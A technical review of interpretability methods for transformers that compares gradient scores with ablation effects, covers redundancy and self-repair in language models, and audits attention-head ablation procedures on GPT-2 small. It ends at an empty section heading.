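Components that can stand in for each other also seem to arise in networks through ordinary training. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found signs of them in small transformers, which have the same basic architecture as current language models. The tasks were to reverse a list of whole numbers from 1 to 99 or sort it by size. Each network had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. That makes 20 components, few enough to ablate every one.

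Ye trained the networks on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven, to see whether they could handle longer lists than they had seen. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. For each network, Ye chose a test length at which it got between 20% and 75% of the lists right, because a network that fails has not learned to generalise and one that nearly always succeeds shows only small ablation effects. Ye trained ten networks per task from different random starting points (seeds) and excluded one reversal network that never reached this range.

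### Two rankings of twenty components

Ye's gradient score is the size of the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to a component's weights:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\|\nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}_b\|}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on batch $b$, there are $B = 50$ batches, and $N_i$ is the number of weights in component $i$. For attention heads, the score includes the weights that determine what the head passes on but not those that determine where it attends. Ye then ablated each component alone, replacing its output once with its mean and once with zero, and recorded the drop in accuracy.

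The average rank correlation between the gradient scores and the mean-ablation effects was 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. With zero ablation, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice between mean and zero ablation does not explain the difference between the tasks.

In the sorting networks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 down to −0.18. With only 20 components, it has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. All nine reversal networks reached that level, but only three of the ten sorting networks did. Ye describes the gradient in the −0.18 network as inversely predictive of causal importance, which is too strong, since two unrelated rankings would often give a value like that. In one network, Ye also compared the gradient with activation patching and got −0.445, but calls this check preliminary.

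The disagreements followed a pattern across layers. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient rank is at least six places above its ablation rank, and a "Hidden Hero" if it is at least six places below. Two unrelated rankings of 20 components would put about 26% of them in each category, or 42 of the 160 heads in the ten sorting networks. The networks had 35 Bloats and 31 Heroes, so the existence of these heads needs no special explanation, but their distribution across layers does. Of the 40 heads in the second layer, 21 were Bloats and one was a Hero. Of the 40 in the last layer, 17 were Heroes and none was a Bloat.

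Ye also reports that particular heads kept their roles across seeds. For example, two of the second-layer heads were Bloats in six of the ten networks. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and 21 Bloats spread over four head positions already average about five per position. The results support a difference between layers but provide little evidence about individual heads.

### What the size of a weight gradient leaves out

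Ye's gradient score does not estimate the effect of an ablation. The reason is visible in an expansion from Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* They wrote it for whole layers, but it holds for any component whose output vanishes when its weights are zero. With $\theta$ for the weights, and $g$ and $H$ for the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to them, setting the weights to zero changes the loss by

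$$-g^\top\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^\top H\theta + R,$$

where $R$ collects the higher-order terms. The size of $g$ alone leaves out the size of the weights, the angle between the weights and the gradient, and all the curvature. Suppose that a component has two weights and that $g = (3, 4)$, which has size 5. If the weights are $(4, -3)$, the first-order effect of removing them is zero. If they are $(3, 4)$, it is −25. Ye's score would be the same in both cases.

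For the matrix that produces a head's output, $g^\top\theta$ equals gradient times activation, which does forecast the effect of zero ablation. The low correlation on sorting is therefore evidence against Ye's score, which differs from the measures researchers use in attribution patching. Ye acknowledges that this score reflects sensitivity to weight changes, and chose it because people often use it to decide which parts of a network to prune.

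The two rankings also use different metrics. The loss has a large gradient where the network gives the right number a low probability and almost no gradient where the network is confidently right, so the gradient score depends mostly on the numbers the network gets wrong. Ablation can lower accuracy only by making the network fail on lists it had got right. The rankings would therefore probably disagree somewhat even if no components were redundant.

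### How many components the joint ablation removed

Ye's evidence for redundancy comes from removing all of a sorting network's Bloats together. The table shows the results for each network, ordered by how well the gradient and mean ablation agreed. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Seed | Rank correlation | Accuracy before | Average drop, one Bloat at a time | Drop, Bloats together |
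|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0.64 | 78% | 4.0 | 52 |
| 42 | 0.55 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |
| 5050 | 0.49 | 72% | 1.0 | 26 |
| 3030 | 0.41 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 |
| 1010 | 0.26 | 66% | 2.5 | 61 |
| 789 | 0.21 | 64% | 1.3 | 36 |
| 6060 | 0.20 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 |
| 4040 | 0.15 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |
| 456 | 0.00 | 65% | 9.5 | 41 |
| 2020 | −0.18 | 67% | 3.6 | 53 |
| Mean | 0.27 | | 3.1 | 43.8 |

In the clearest case, seed 4040, removing the Bloats one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

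Ye divides 43.8 by 3.1 and concludes that joint ablation does 14 times the damage that individual results predict. But 3.1 points is the average damage from removing one component. If the effects added up, removing $k$ components would do $3.1k$ points of damage, so even with two components the predicted damage would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7.

Ye does not give $k$ for this test, but it was probably larger than two. The accuracies are all whole percentages, so if the individual drops were too, an average of two of them would end in .0 or .5. Averages such as 1.3, 2.7 and 3.6 therefore suggest that Ye removed three or more components from some networks. Ye most likely removed every Bloat. The ten networks had 35 Bloat heads, an average of 3.5 each, which gives an additive prediction of about 11 points and a ratio of about 4. Any MLPs that also counted as Bloats would lower the ratio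 further.

Elsewhere Ye reports a drop of 25.4 points from removing only the top two Bloats in each sorting network. If those two had typical individual effects, the additive prediction is 6.2 points and the ratio is again about 4. The two figures are therefore compatible, and both suggest that removing the components together does much more damage than removing them separately, though far less than 14 times more. In seed 42, however, removing the Bloats together caused a drop of 14 points, less than the 18 that even two average single drops would predict.

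### Which method missed the redundant components

Ye argues that the gradient overrates individually dispensable components because it can't detect that they are redundant. But the joint ablation shows that the sorting networks depend on these components as a group. Single ablation therefore missed them by giving them low scores, while the gradient gave them high ones.

Removing just two components from each class gives the same picture:

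| Task | Drop from removing two Heroes | Drop from removing two Bloats |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 13.9 | 25.4 |

Ye's abstract cites the 36.4-point drop as evidence that the gradient underrates essential components, but that figure comes from reversal, where the gradient ranking was mostly right. On sorting, where the rankings disagreed, the components that the gradient ranked highly mattered more when Ye removed them in pairs. The drops vary widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the sorting Bloats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

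The gradient also does not reliably detect redundancy. It missed both components in the earlier network $y = \min(1, a + b)$, whose output was flat. Ye's networks were making many mistakes on the long lists, so their loss was not flat and their redundant components could have large gradients. In a network that had mastered the task, the same components might have had almost no gradient.

Something other than redundancy could also explain the large joint drops. Ye defined Bloats partly by their low ablation ranks, so small individual effects are built into the category. Exact-match accuracy can also hide a head's contribution, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Suppose the correct number leads its nearest rival by 3 units of score, and each of four heads contributes 1 unit of that lead. Removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all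 four makes it wrong, even though no head duplicates another's work. Measuring the lead would help to separate the two explanations. The heads' individual effects on the lead should add up to their joint effect if they contribute separately, but fall well short of it if they duplicate one another.

A fair comparison would also remove the same number of randomly chosen components, since removing any fifth of a small network may severely damage its performance. Ye reports no such test. Differences between seeds weakly support redundancy, because joint ablation tended to do more damage in networks where the gradient and single ablation disagreed more. The correlation is −0.44, which could easily occur by chance with ten networks.

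### Why early layers have large gradients

On sorting, the average weight gradient of the heads was 0.139 in the first layer, then 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052. Ye attributes the decline to the architecture. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. If $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what that layer adds, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

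A change in an early layer's output can reach the end directly or by way of any combination of later layers. Abbes and colleagues express this through the backward signal $b_l$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output:

$$b_l = \left(\prod_{j>l} (I + J_j)\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}$$

The matrix $J_j$ holds the slopes of layer $j$, the identity matrix $I$ represents the direct route past it, and $h_L$ is the final stream. In a four-layer network, the first layer's output has eight routes to the end and the last layer's has one. If the routes mostly reinforce each other, early layers get larger gradients, but Abbes and colleagues note that the routes can also cancel. The number of routes also doesn't explain why Ye's second layer has a larger gradient than the first.

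Gradients also shrank with depth on reversal, where the gradient and ablation rankings agreed well, so the decline alone can't explain why the rankings disagreed on sorting. The difference must lie in how the tasks distribute ablation effects across the layers. Ye suggests that reversal spreads a simple rule about positions over the whole network, while sorting relies on late layers to compare numbers. Qi and Zhong found that a small transformer used such comparisons to sort lists without repeated numbers. It attended only to numbers larger than the last one it had produced, then output the smallest of them. Ye did not test whether the sorting networks in the experiment used this procedure or where in the network they compared numbers.

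The architecture alone doesn't make the two methods more likely to disagree. To first order, removing layer $l$ changes the loss by $-b_l^\top f_l$, which contains the same backward signal as the gradient. Extra routes to the output can therefore increase both an early layer's gradient and its ablation effect. In pretrained Qwen and Llama models, Abbes and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.47 between the size of a layer's weight gradient and the damage from bypassing the layer.

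Their main result concerns a different disagreement, between ablation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a new task). They measured how much the loss rose when they bypassed each layer, and how far fine-tuning moved each layer's weights. Bypassing a layer with a steep gradient and high curvature can raise the loss a lot even if fine-tuning moves its weights only a little, because high curvature means a small step is enough to reach the minimum.

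Across eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.39. Removing early layers did a lot of damage, while late layers changed most during fine-tuning. The correlations were close to zero in the two largest transformers, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. They averaged 0.24 in four Mamba models, which are state-space models that process a sequence by updating a small running state instead of using attention. Abbes and colleagues first fine-tuned small add-on matrices, then repeated the measurement on 13 models by fine-tuning every weight. The sign of the correlation stayed the same in all 13.

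They also try to derive the negative correlation from the transformer's architecture. They assume that the first layer alone brings the input into the residual stream, that its contribution is at least $\kappa$ times as large as any later layer's, and that this contribution has a consistent effect on the loss. They also assume that no layer's slopes exceed $\beta$ in size, and that the late half of the network holds at least a fraction $\tau$, more than half, of the gradient available to fine-tuning after an adjustment for curvature. For a network with $L$ layers they obtain

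$$\text{early half's share of ablation effects} \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L},$$

$$\text{late half's share of fine-tuning changes} \;\ge\; \tau .$$

The bound on ablation is very weak. With 32 layers, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 10$, it guarantees the early half only 1.5% of the total effect. The bound on fine-tuning nearly restates an assumption, and its proof has a gap, because it treats a share of the squared changes as the same share of the unsquared changes. Suppose ten early layers each change by 1, one late layer changes by 4 and nine late layers don't change. The late half then accounts for 62% of the squared total but only 29% of the unsquared total.

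Even valid bounds on the two halves would not determine the sign of a rank correlation, which depends on the order of every layer. Abbes and colleagues therefore add a condition, which they say is empirical, that ablation effects never rise with depth and fine-tuning changes never fall. For Mamba, they argue that no layer has the first layer's special role and that influence fades with distance between layers. They support the fading with a property of Mamba's running state, but that state carries information between tokens, not between layers. Their measurements are good evidence that the two families differ, but their architectural explanation remains a conjecture.

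### Ablating pairs and groups

Ablating two components together shows whether their effects add up. If $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the drops in the metric from removing components $i$ and $j$ alone, and $E_{ij}$ is the drop from removing both, their interaction is

$$I_{ij} = E_{ij} - E_i - E_j .$$

The interaction is zero when the effects are independent. For $y = \min(1, a + b)$ it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, a sign of redundancy. It can be negative when two components form a chain. If $b$ only passes on what $a$ produced, removing either one lowers the output by 1 and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

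A network with $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs its own ablation run. Ye's networks have 190 pairs each, so testing every pair in all ten sorting networks would take 1,900 runs, which is little computation for models this small. The attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and the neuron activations of Chinchilla 70B on a long prompt form about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$.

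Ablating pairs also misses redundancy among three or more components. Testing all triples in one of Ye's networks would take another 1,140 ablations, and testing every possible subset would take about a million.

Researchers usually have to choose in advance which components to ablate together. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* groups them by architecture, dropping whole blocks, MLP layers or attention layers from large language models. Ye's results suggest instead grouping the components that have large gradients but small effects when ablated individually, and removing them all at once. This adds one ablation per network, plus one for each random group of the same size used for comparison. The comparison matters more for larger groups, because replacing more outputs at once inserts more false information, which does damage of its own.

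If the chosen group stands out, the researcher can restore its members one at a time while the others stay ablated, which takes $k$ more runs for a group of $k$ components. If restoring one component brings the behaviour back, that component can produce it without the rest of the group. The drop from ablating the whole group can't establish this on its own. In seed 4040, where accuracy fell to zero, a few of these runs would have been enough to distinguish interchangeable heads from heads that each supply part of the answer.

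## Language models that compensate for an ablation

Redundant components, like those suggested by Ye's joint ablations, can make one another look unimportant when ablated, without changing their outputs. In language models, later components often do change their outputs after an ablation, which offsets part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair, but the later components are only computing their usual functions on unusual inputs, not acting with the purpose the name suggests. Self-repair can make a component's total effect much smaller than its direct effect, so a ranking by ablation can put important components near the bottom.

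### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They identified three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name (Mary, not John) and copy it to the output. To check whether other heads did the same, they ablated all three together, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. The model's preference for Mary over John fell by only 5%.

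When they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, they found new ones, and they called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied John.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what the backups contribute in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the score difference between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, and the difference fell by a further 0.57. This is causal evidence that the backups were compensating. The further drop is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, so something else, perhaps other late heads, presumably made up the rest.

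### Measuring compensation in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, measured the direct effects of all later layers again, and added up the changes to get the compensation.

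In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

"The Hydra Effect" found that takeover by another attention layer accounts for only part of the compensation. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers suppressing the most likely token less.

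Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They subtract the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's score:

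$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was rarely complete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had raised the correct token's score raised the score further. Average self-repair is therefore a poor guide to what an ablation will do on a particular prompt.

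### How the effects add up

Self-repair can arise in two ways that produce the same ablation result. Suppose a head's output $a$ is 1 and adds 1 to the metric directly, and a researcher ablates the head by setting $a$ to zero. With standing opposition, which Rushing and Nanda use as an example, a later component always subtracts $0.7a$. With a dormant backup, the later component outputs nothing while $a$ is at least 0.7 and makes up the shortfall when $a$ is lower.

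| | Standing opposition | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later component's output | $-0.7a$ | $\max(0,\, 0.7 - a)$ |
| Metric before ablation | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Metric after ablation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Direct effect of the head | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compensation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total effect (direct effect minus compensation) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Both networks have the same direct effect, compensation and total effect. If the compensation were stronger, the total effect could be zero in either case, even though the head was active in the intact network. In the backup case the head supplied the entire score, and in the opposition case it supplied the signal that the later component partly cancelled.

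The gradient differs between the two cases. Opposition is already active at $a = 1$, so the slope there is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, and the gradient correctly predicts the total effect. The backup is off at $a = 1$ and passes no gradient, so the slope is 1. The gradient score therefore equals the direct effect and omits the compensation.

Which effect a gradient measures therefore depends on what the researcher lets respond. Let $u$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the metric, and $S$ the scale of the final normalisation, held fixed. As before, $J_j$ holds the slopes of layer $j$. For a component in layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers,

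$$\text{direct contribution} = \frac{1}{S}\, u^\top a,$$

$$\text{gradient times activation} = \frac{1}{S}\, u^\top (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{l+1})\, a .$$

Researchers call the first quantity direct logit attribution. Gradient times activation reduces to it when the gradient is blocked through every later layer. Attribution patching uses ordinary backpropagation, which keeps the $J$ terms and so includes the first-order response of later layers. Averaging the full gradient along the component's own path, as in the earlier formula for single ablations, also captures a backup that switches on partway along that path.

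### Opposition that is present before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed a component's output gradually, because a single ablation cannot show whether later components switch on or merely stop opposing. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, with one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

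They set these neurons to values between their activations on the two statements in a pair. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the neuron's own activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. A unit that switches on only after the signal is lost would contribute a constant amount and then jump. Most units instead followed a straight line:

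$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of unit $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of it that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, so these units helped more, or opposed less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

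Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of a coupling that already existed. If so, most cases resemble standing opposition, and a gradient from the intact network should already include much of the compensation. Their evidence comes mainly from one task and from units they selected for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The other three may respond differently.

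Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the opposition from copy-suppression heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads also reduced the suppression, but it did not make the backup heads contribute more. The backup heads must therefore have been responding to some other effect of the full ablation.

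### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Some self-repair requires no later component to change its output at all. Before a language model computes its final scores, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. With $S'$ for the scale after the ablation and no other response, Rushing and Nanda derive

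$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Even a small change in scale matters because it multiplies the whole score. Suppose that the correct token's score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

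Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values for individual tokens. Elsewhere they give 30% as the share of self-repair that rescaling explains, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restores 70% of a head's direct effect and rescaling restores 30% of that effect, rescaling accounts for 43% of the self-repair.

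The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. When one Pythia-160M head was ablated on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream every time, and resample ablation did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. This is consistent with the larger estimate because they replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the backup heads' ablation effects still grew by about 80% as much, so rescaling explains little of that growth.

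### Finding a backup before it is needed

A perfectly dormant backup has zero gradient and zero ablation effect in the intact network, like the components in $y = \min(1, a + b)$. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing.

To address this, they measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They scored several rankings on how well each separated Wang and colleagues' eight backups from the other 133 candidate heads. The score is the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing scores 0.5.

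| State of the network | Ablation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.67 (best of three) |
| Name movers removed | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Change between the two | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Gradients and ablations did about equally well in each row. The scores depended on whether the name movers had been ablated, so the two methods could agree in the intact model and still miss the backups. The high scores are partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads, because they also looked for heads that mattered after the name movers were removed.

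Gong and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't depend on those labels. After the name movers were removed, holding the top eight heads from their ranking at their original outputs reduced the score difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, however, the method's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. It also requires the researcher to know which components to remove first.

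### The opposite mismatch in reward models

Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect. In early layers, the total effect is often the larger one, because these layers affect the output mainly through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effects in early layers.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two kinds of measurement in reward models, which give each response a single score that developers use to train chat models. A reward model's final step multiplies the residual stream by a fixed vector $w_r$. Nadaf scored each component by projecting its output $a$ onto this vector ($w_r^\top a$), a form of direct logit attribution that involves no intervention. Nadaf then patched each component, replacing its activations on the preferred response with those on the rejected one.

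Each model had 64 components, an attention layer and an MLP in each of 32 layers. The rank correlations between the sizes of the two scores were:

| Response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest projections, but patching the first two MLPs and the first attention layer had the largest effects. On the correctness pair, patching attention layers nearer the middle had the largest effects.

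Nadaf used about 695 response pairs per model for other experiments, but each correlation in this comparison comes from one pair. Three pairs per model are enough to show that the rankings can disagree badly, but too few to establish the typical correlation.

Nadaf attributes the weak patching effects of late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for their loss. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, which had the highest projection and almost no patching effect. Only the final normalisation and $w_r$ come after it, so no later component could have compensated. A more plausible explanation is that the two measures use different baselines. A projection compares a component's output with zero, whereas patching compares it with the component's output on the other response. A component whose output is similar for both responses can therefore have a large projection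 and almost no patching effect. The projection also leaves out the final normalisation.

The large effects in early layers need similar caution. Patching the first MLP changed the helpfulness score by 30.3, but preferred and rejected responses in that category differed by only 6.4 on average. The patch replaced the MLP's output at every token while leaving the original text's embeddings in place, so later layers received a mixture of two responses. Much of the effect may be the kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than evidence that the first MLP evaluates helpfulness.

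### Choosing between direct and total effects

The direct effect measures what a component added to the output on a particular run, given everything else the network computed. Researchers can use it to find which components contributed directly to the answer. It does not reliably identify the components the answer depended on, because a head that supplies essential information to later layers can have a direct effect of zero.

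The total effect is how much the model's output changes when the component takes a different value and the rest of the network responds. Anyone who plans to prune or disable a component needs this number, because it includes any compensation by later components. But a small total effect can mean either that the component did nothing or that later components made up for its loss. To find out which, the researcher has to repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs.

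## When ablating one attention head supports a causal claim

A large ablation effect can be as hard to interpret as a small one. Researchers often judge how necessary a head is by how much performance drops when they ablate it, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes. Huang (2026) audited this procedure on GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* and found that the conclusion depended on where in the layer activations were set to zero, how the model was scored, and which other heads it was compared with.

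### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers at every token. The layer joins these into one list of 768 numbers, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_{12})$, and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection:

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h + b$$

Here $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that applies to head $h$, and $b$ is a fixed bias. The result $o$ also has 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A researcher can ablate head $h$ by setting $z_h$ to zero, which removes $z_h W_h$ from all 768 numbers of $o$.

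An existing program that Huang audited instead zeroed the first 64 numbers of $o$ to ablate the first head, the next 64 to ablate the second, and so on. The projection has already mixed the heads' outputs by that point, so the program removed all 12 heads' contributions to those 64 positions and left the chosen head's contribution to the other 704 in place.

Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1, and the projection computes their sum and difference, giving (4, 2). Removing the first head leaves (1, −1), but zeroing the first number of the projection's output gives (0, 2).

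Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common, although two unrelated rankings would give that result 84% of the time. Huang's corrected code includes automated tests to check that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that switching it off restores the original output.

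A gradient can provide another test. If the program shrinks a head's output by 1% instead of removing it, the metric should fall by almost exactly 1% of gradient times activation. A clear mismatch suggests that the program is changing something else. The researcher has to take the gradient at $z_h$, because a gradient at the wrong part of $o$ would match the wrong ablation and the test would miss the error. Summing the scores over a layer would miss it too, because the projection is linear and gradient times activation therefore has the same total over the 12 heads as over the 12 slices of $o$, apart from the bias.

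### Floors and ceilings

Huang tested GPT-2 small on two tasks with 200 examples each. In the copying task, the prompt lists four unrelated words, then repeats the first three, and the model should produce the fourth. In the arithmetic task, the model should add two numbers between 1 and 20. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples.

Accuracy on arithmetic was already at its floor, so no ablation could lower it. Scoring heads by accuracy would therefore suggest that none of them mattered for arithmetic, even if some did. Ablation can lower copying accuracy, but that measure, like Ye's exact-match accuracy, can miss damage that leaves the top answer unchanged.

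Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats. The average was −0.83 on copying, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 on arithmetic, or about 0.06%. An ablation that lowers the log-probability by 0.41 nats multiplies the probability by 0.66, which would reduce 44% to 29%. The correct word could easily remain the model's most probable output.

Ablating a head can still lower the log-probability of the correct answer on the arithmetic task, but it is unclear what that would mean. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so an ablation can't damage its ability to do them. The drop might only mean that the model is less likely to produce a number at all. Mueller and colleagues, who also measured 0% accuracy for GPT-2 small on addition, advise that a model should generally be able to perform a task before researchers analyse how it does so.

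Gradients don't solve this problem. Accuracy changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and gradient methods need a continuous metric such as log-probability. The slope of log-probability with respect to the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This slope is close to 1 when $p$ is near 0, and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Gradients can therefore be large on a task the model can't do, so a large gradient is not evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

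### Held-out prompts and comparable heads

When estimates of ablation effects are noisy, the largest ones are partly due to luck. Suppose that none of the 144 heads had any effect and that each estimate had random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest estimates would still average about 0.1 nats, but estimates for the same heads on new prompts would average about zero.

To avoid this bias, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Luck had little influence on the choice in this case, since the 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two halves (a rank correlation of 0.974).

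Even if the drop is real, ablating any comparable head might have caused a similar one. Three of the five selected heads were in the first layer and one was in the second. Every later layer receives their output, so removing almost any head from those two layers might do general damage.

Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets that had as many heads from each layer as the selected set but included none of the selected heads. The table gives the average effect, in nats, of removing heads one at a time, both in GPT-2 and in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative on which Huang repeated the experiment.

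| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

None of the control sets matched the selected heads on copying, but that was close to guaranteed because Huang had picked the top five heads and the ranking was stable. The better evidence is that, in GPT-2 small, removing a selected head did eight times as much damage as removing another head from the same layers. If removing those other heads had also done an average of 0.4 nats of damage, the result would have shown only that the layers were sensitive to losing any head.

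The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Removing the selected heads also lowered the arithmetic score by 0.273 nats, two thirds of their effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it.

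DistilGPT2 showed a clear difference, but in both models the comparison relies on an arithmetic task that the model always fails. A second task that the model can perform would be a better control. Huang claims only that removing the heads has a reproducible effect larger than that of removing matched heads, not that the heads carry out the copying.

Control heads are worth matching on output size as well as layer, because removing a head with a large output may do more damage simply because the change is bigger. *ObserverBench* (2026) used control heads from the same layer with similar attention patterns and output sizes, and the eight selected heads still had much larger effects than the controls on 256 new prompts.

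The number of control sets matters too. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random control with eight more draws, the results in OLMo 1B stayed within about one percentage point, but an apparent effect in Pythia 1B turned out to be mostly variation between draws.

Matching can also become impossible when researchers select too many heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads from a reasoning model and compared them with other heads from the same layers. In some late layers, the selected group contained more than half the heads, so the control group had to include some of the same heads.

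Gradient scores need the same safeguards. Some heads also rank high by chance when ranked by gradient, and a head that supports almost everything the model does can have a large gradient on any task. But one backward pass scores every head on a prompt, so it takes little compute to check whether a head stands out on one task or on dozens.

### Damage from the replacement value

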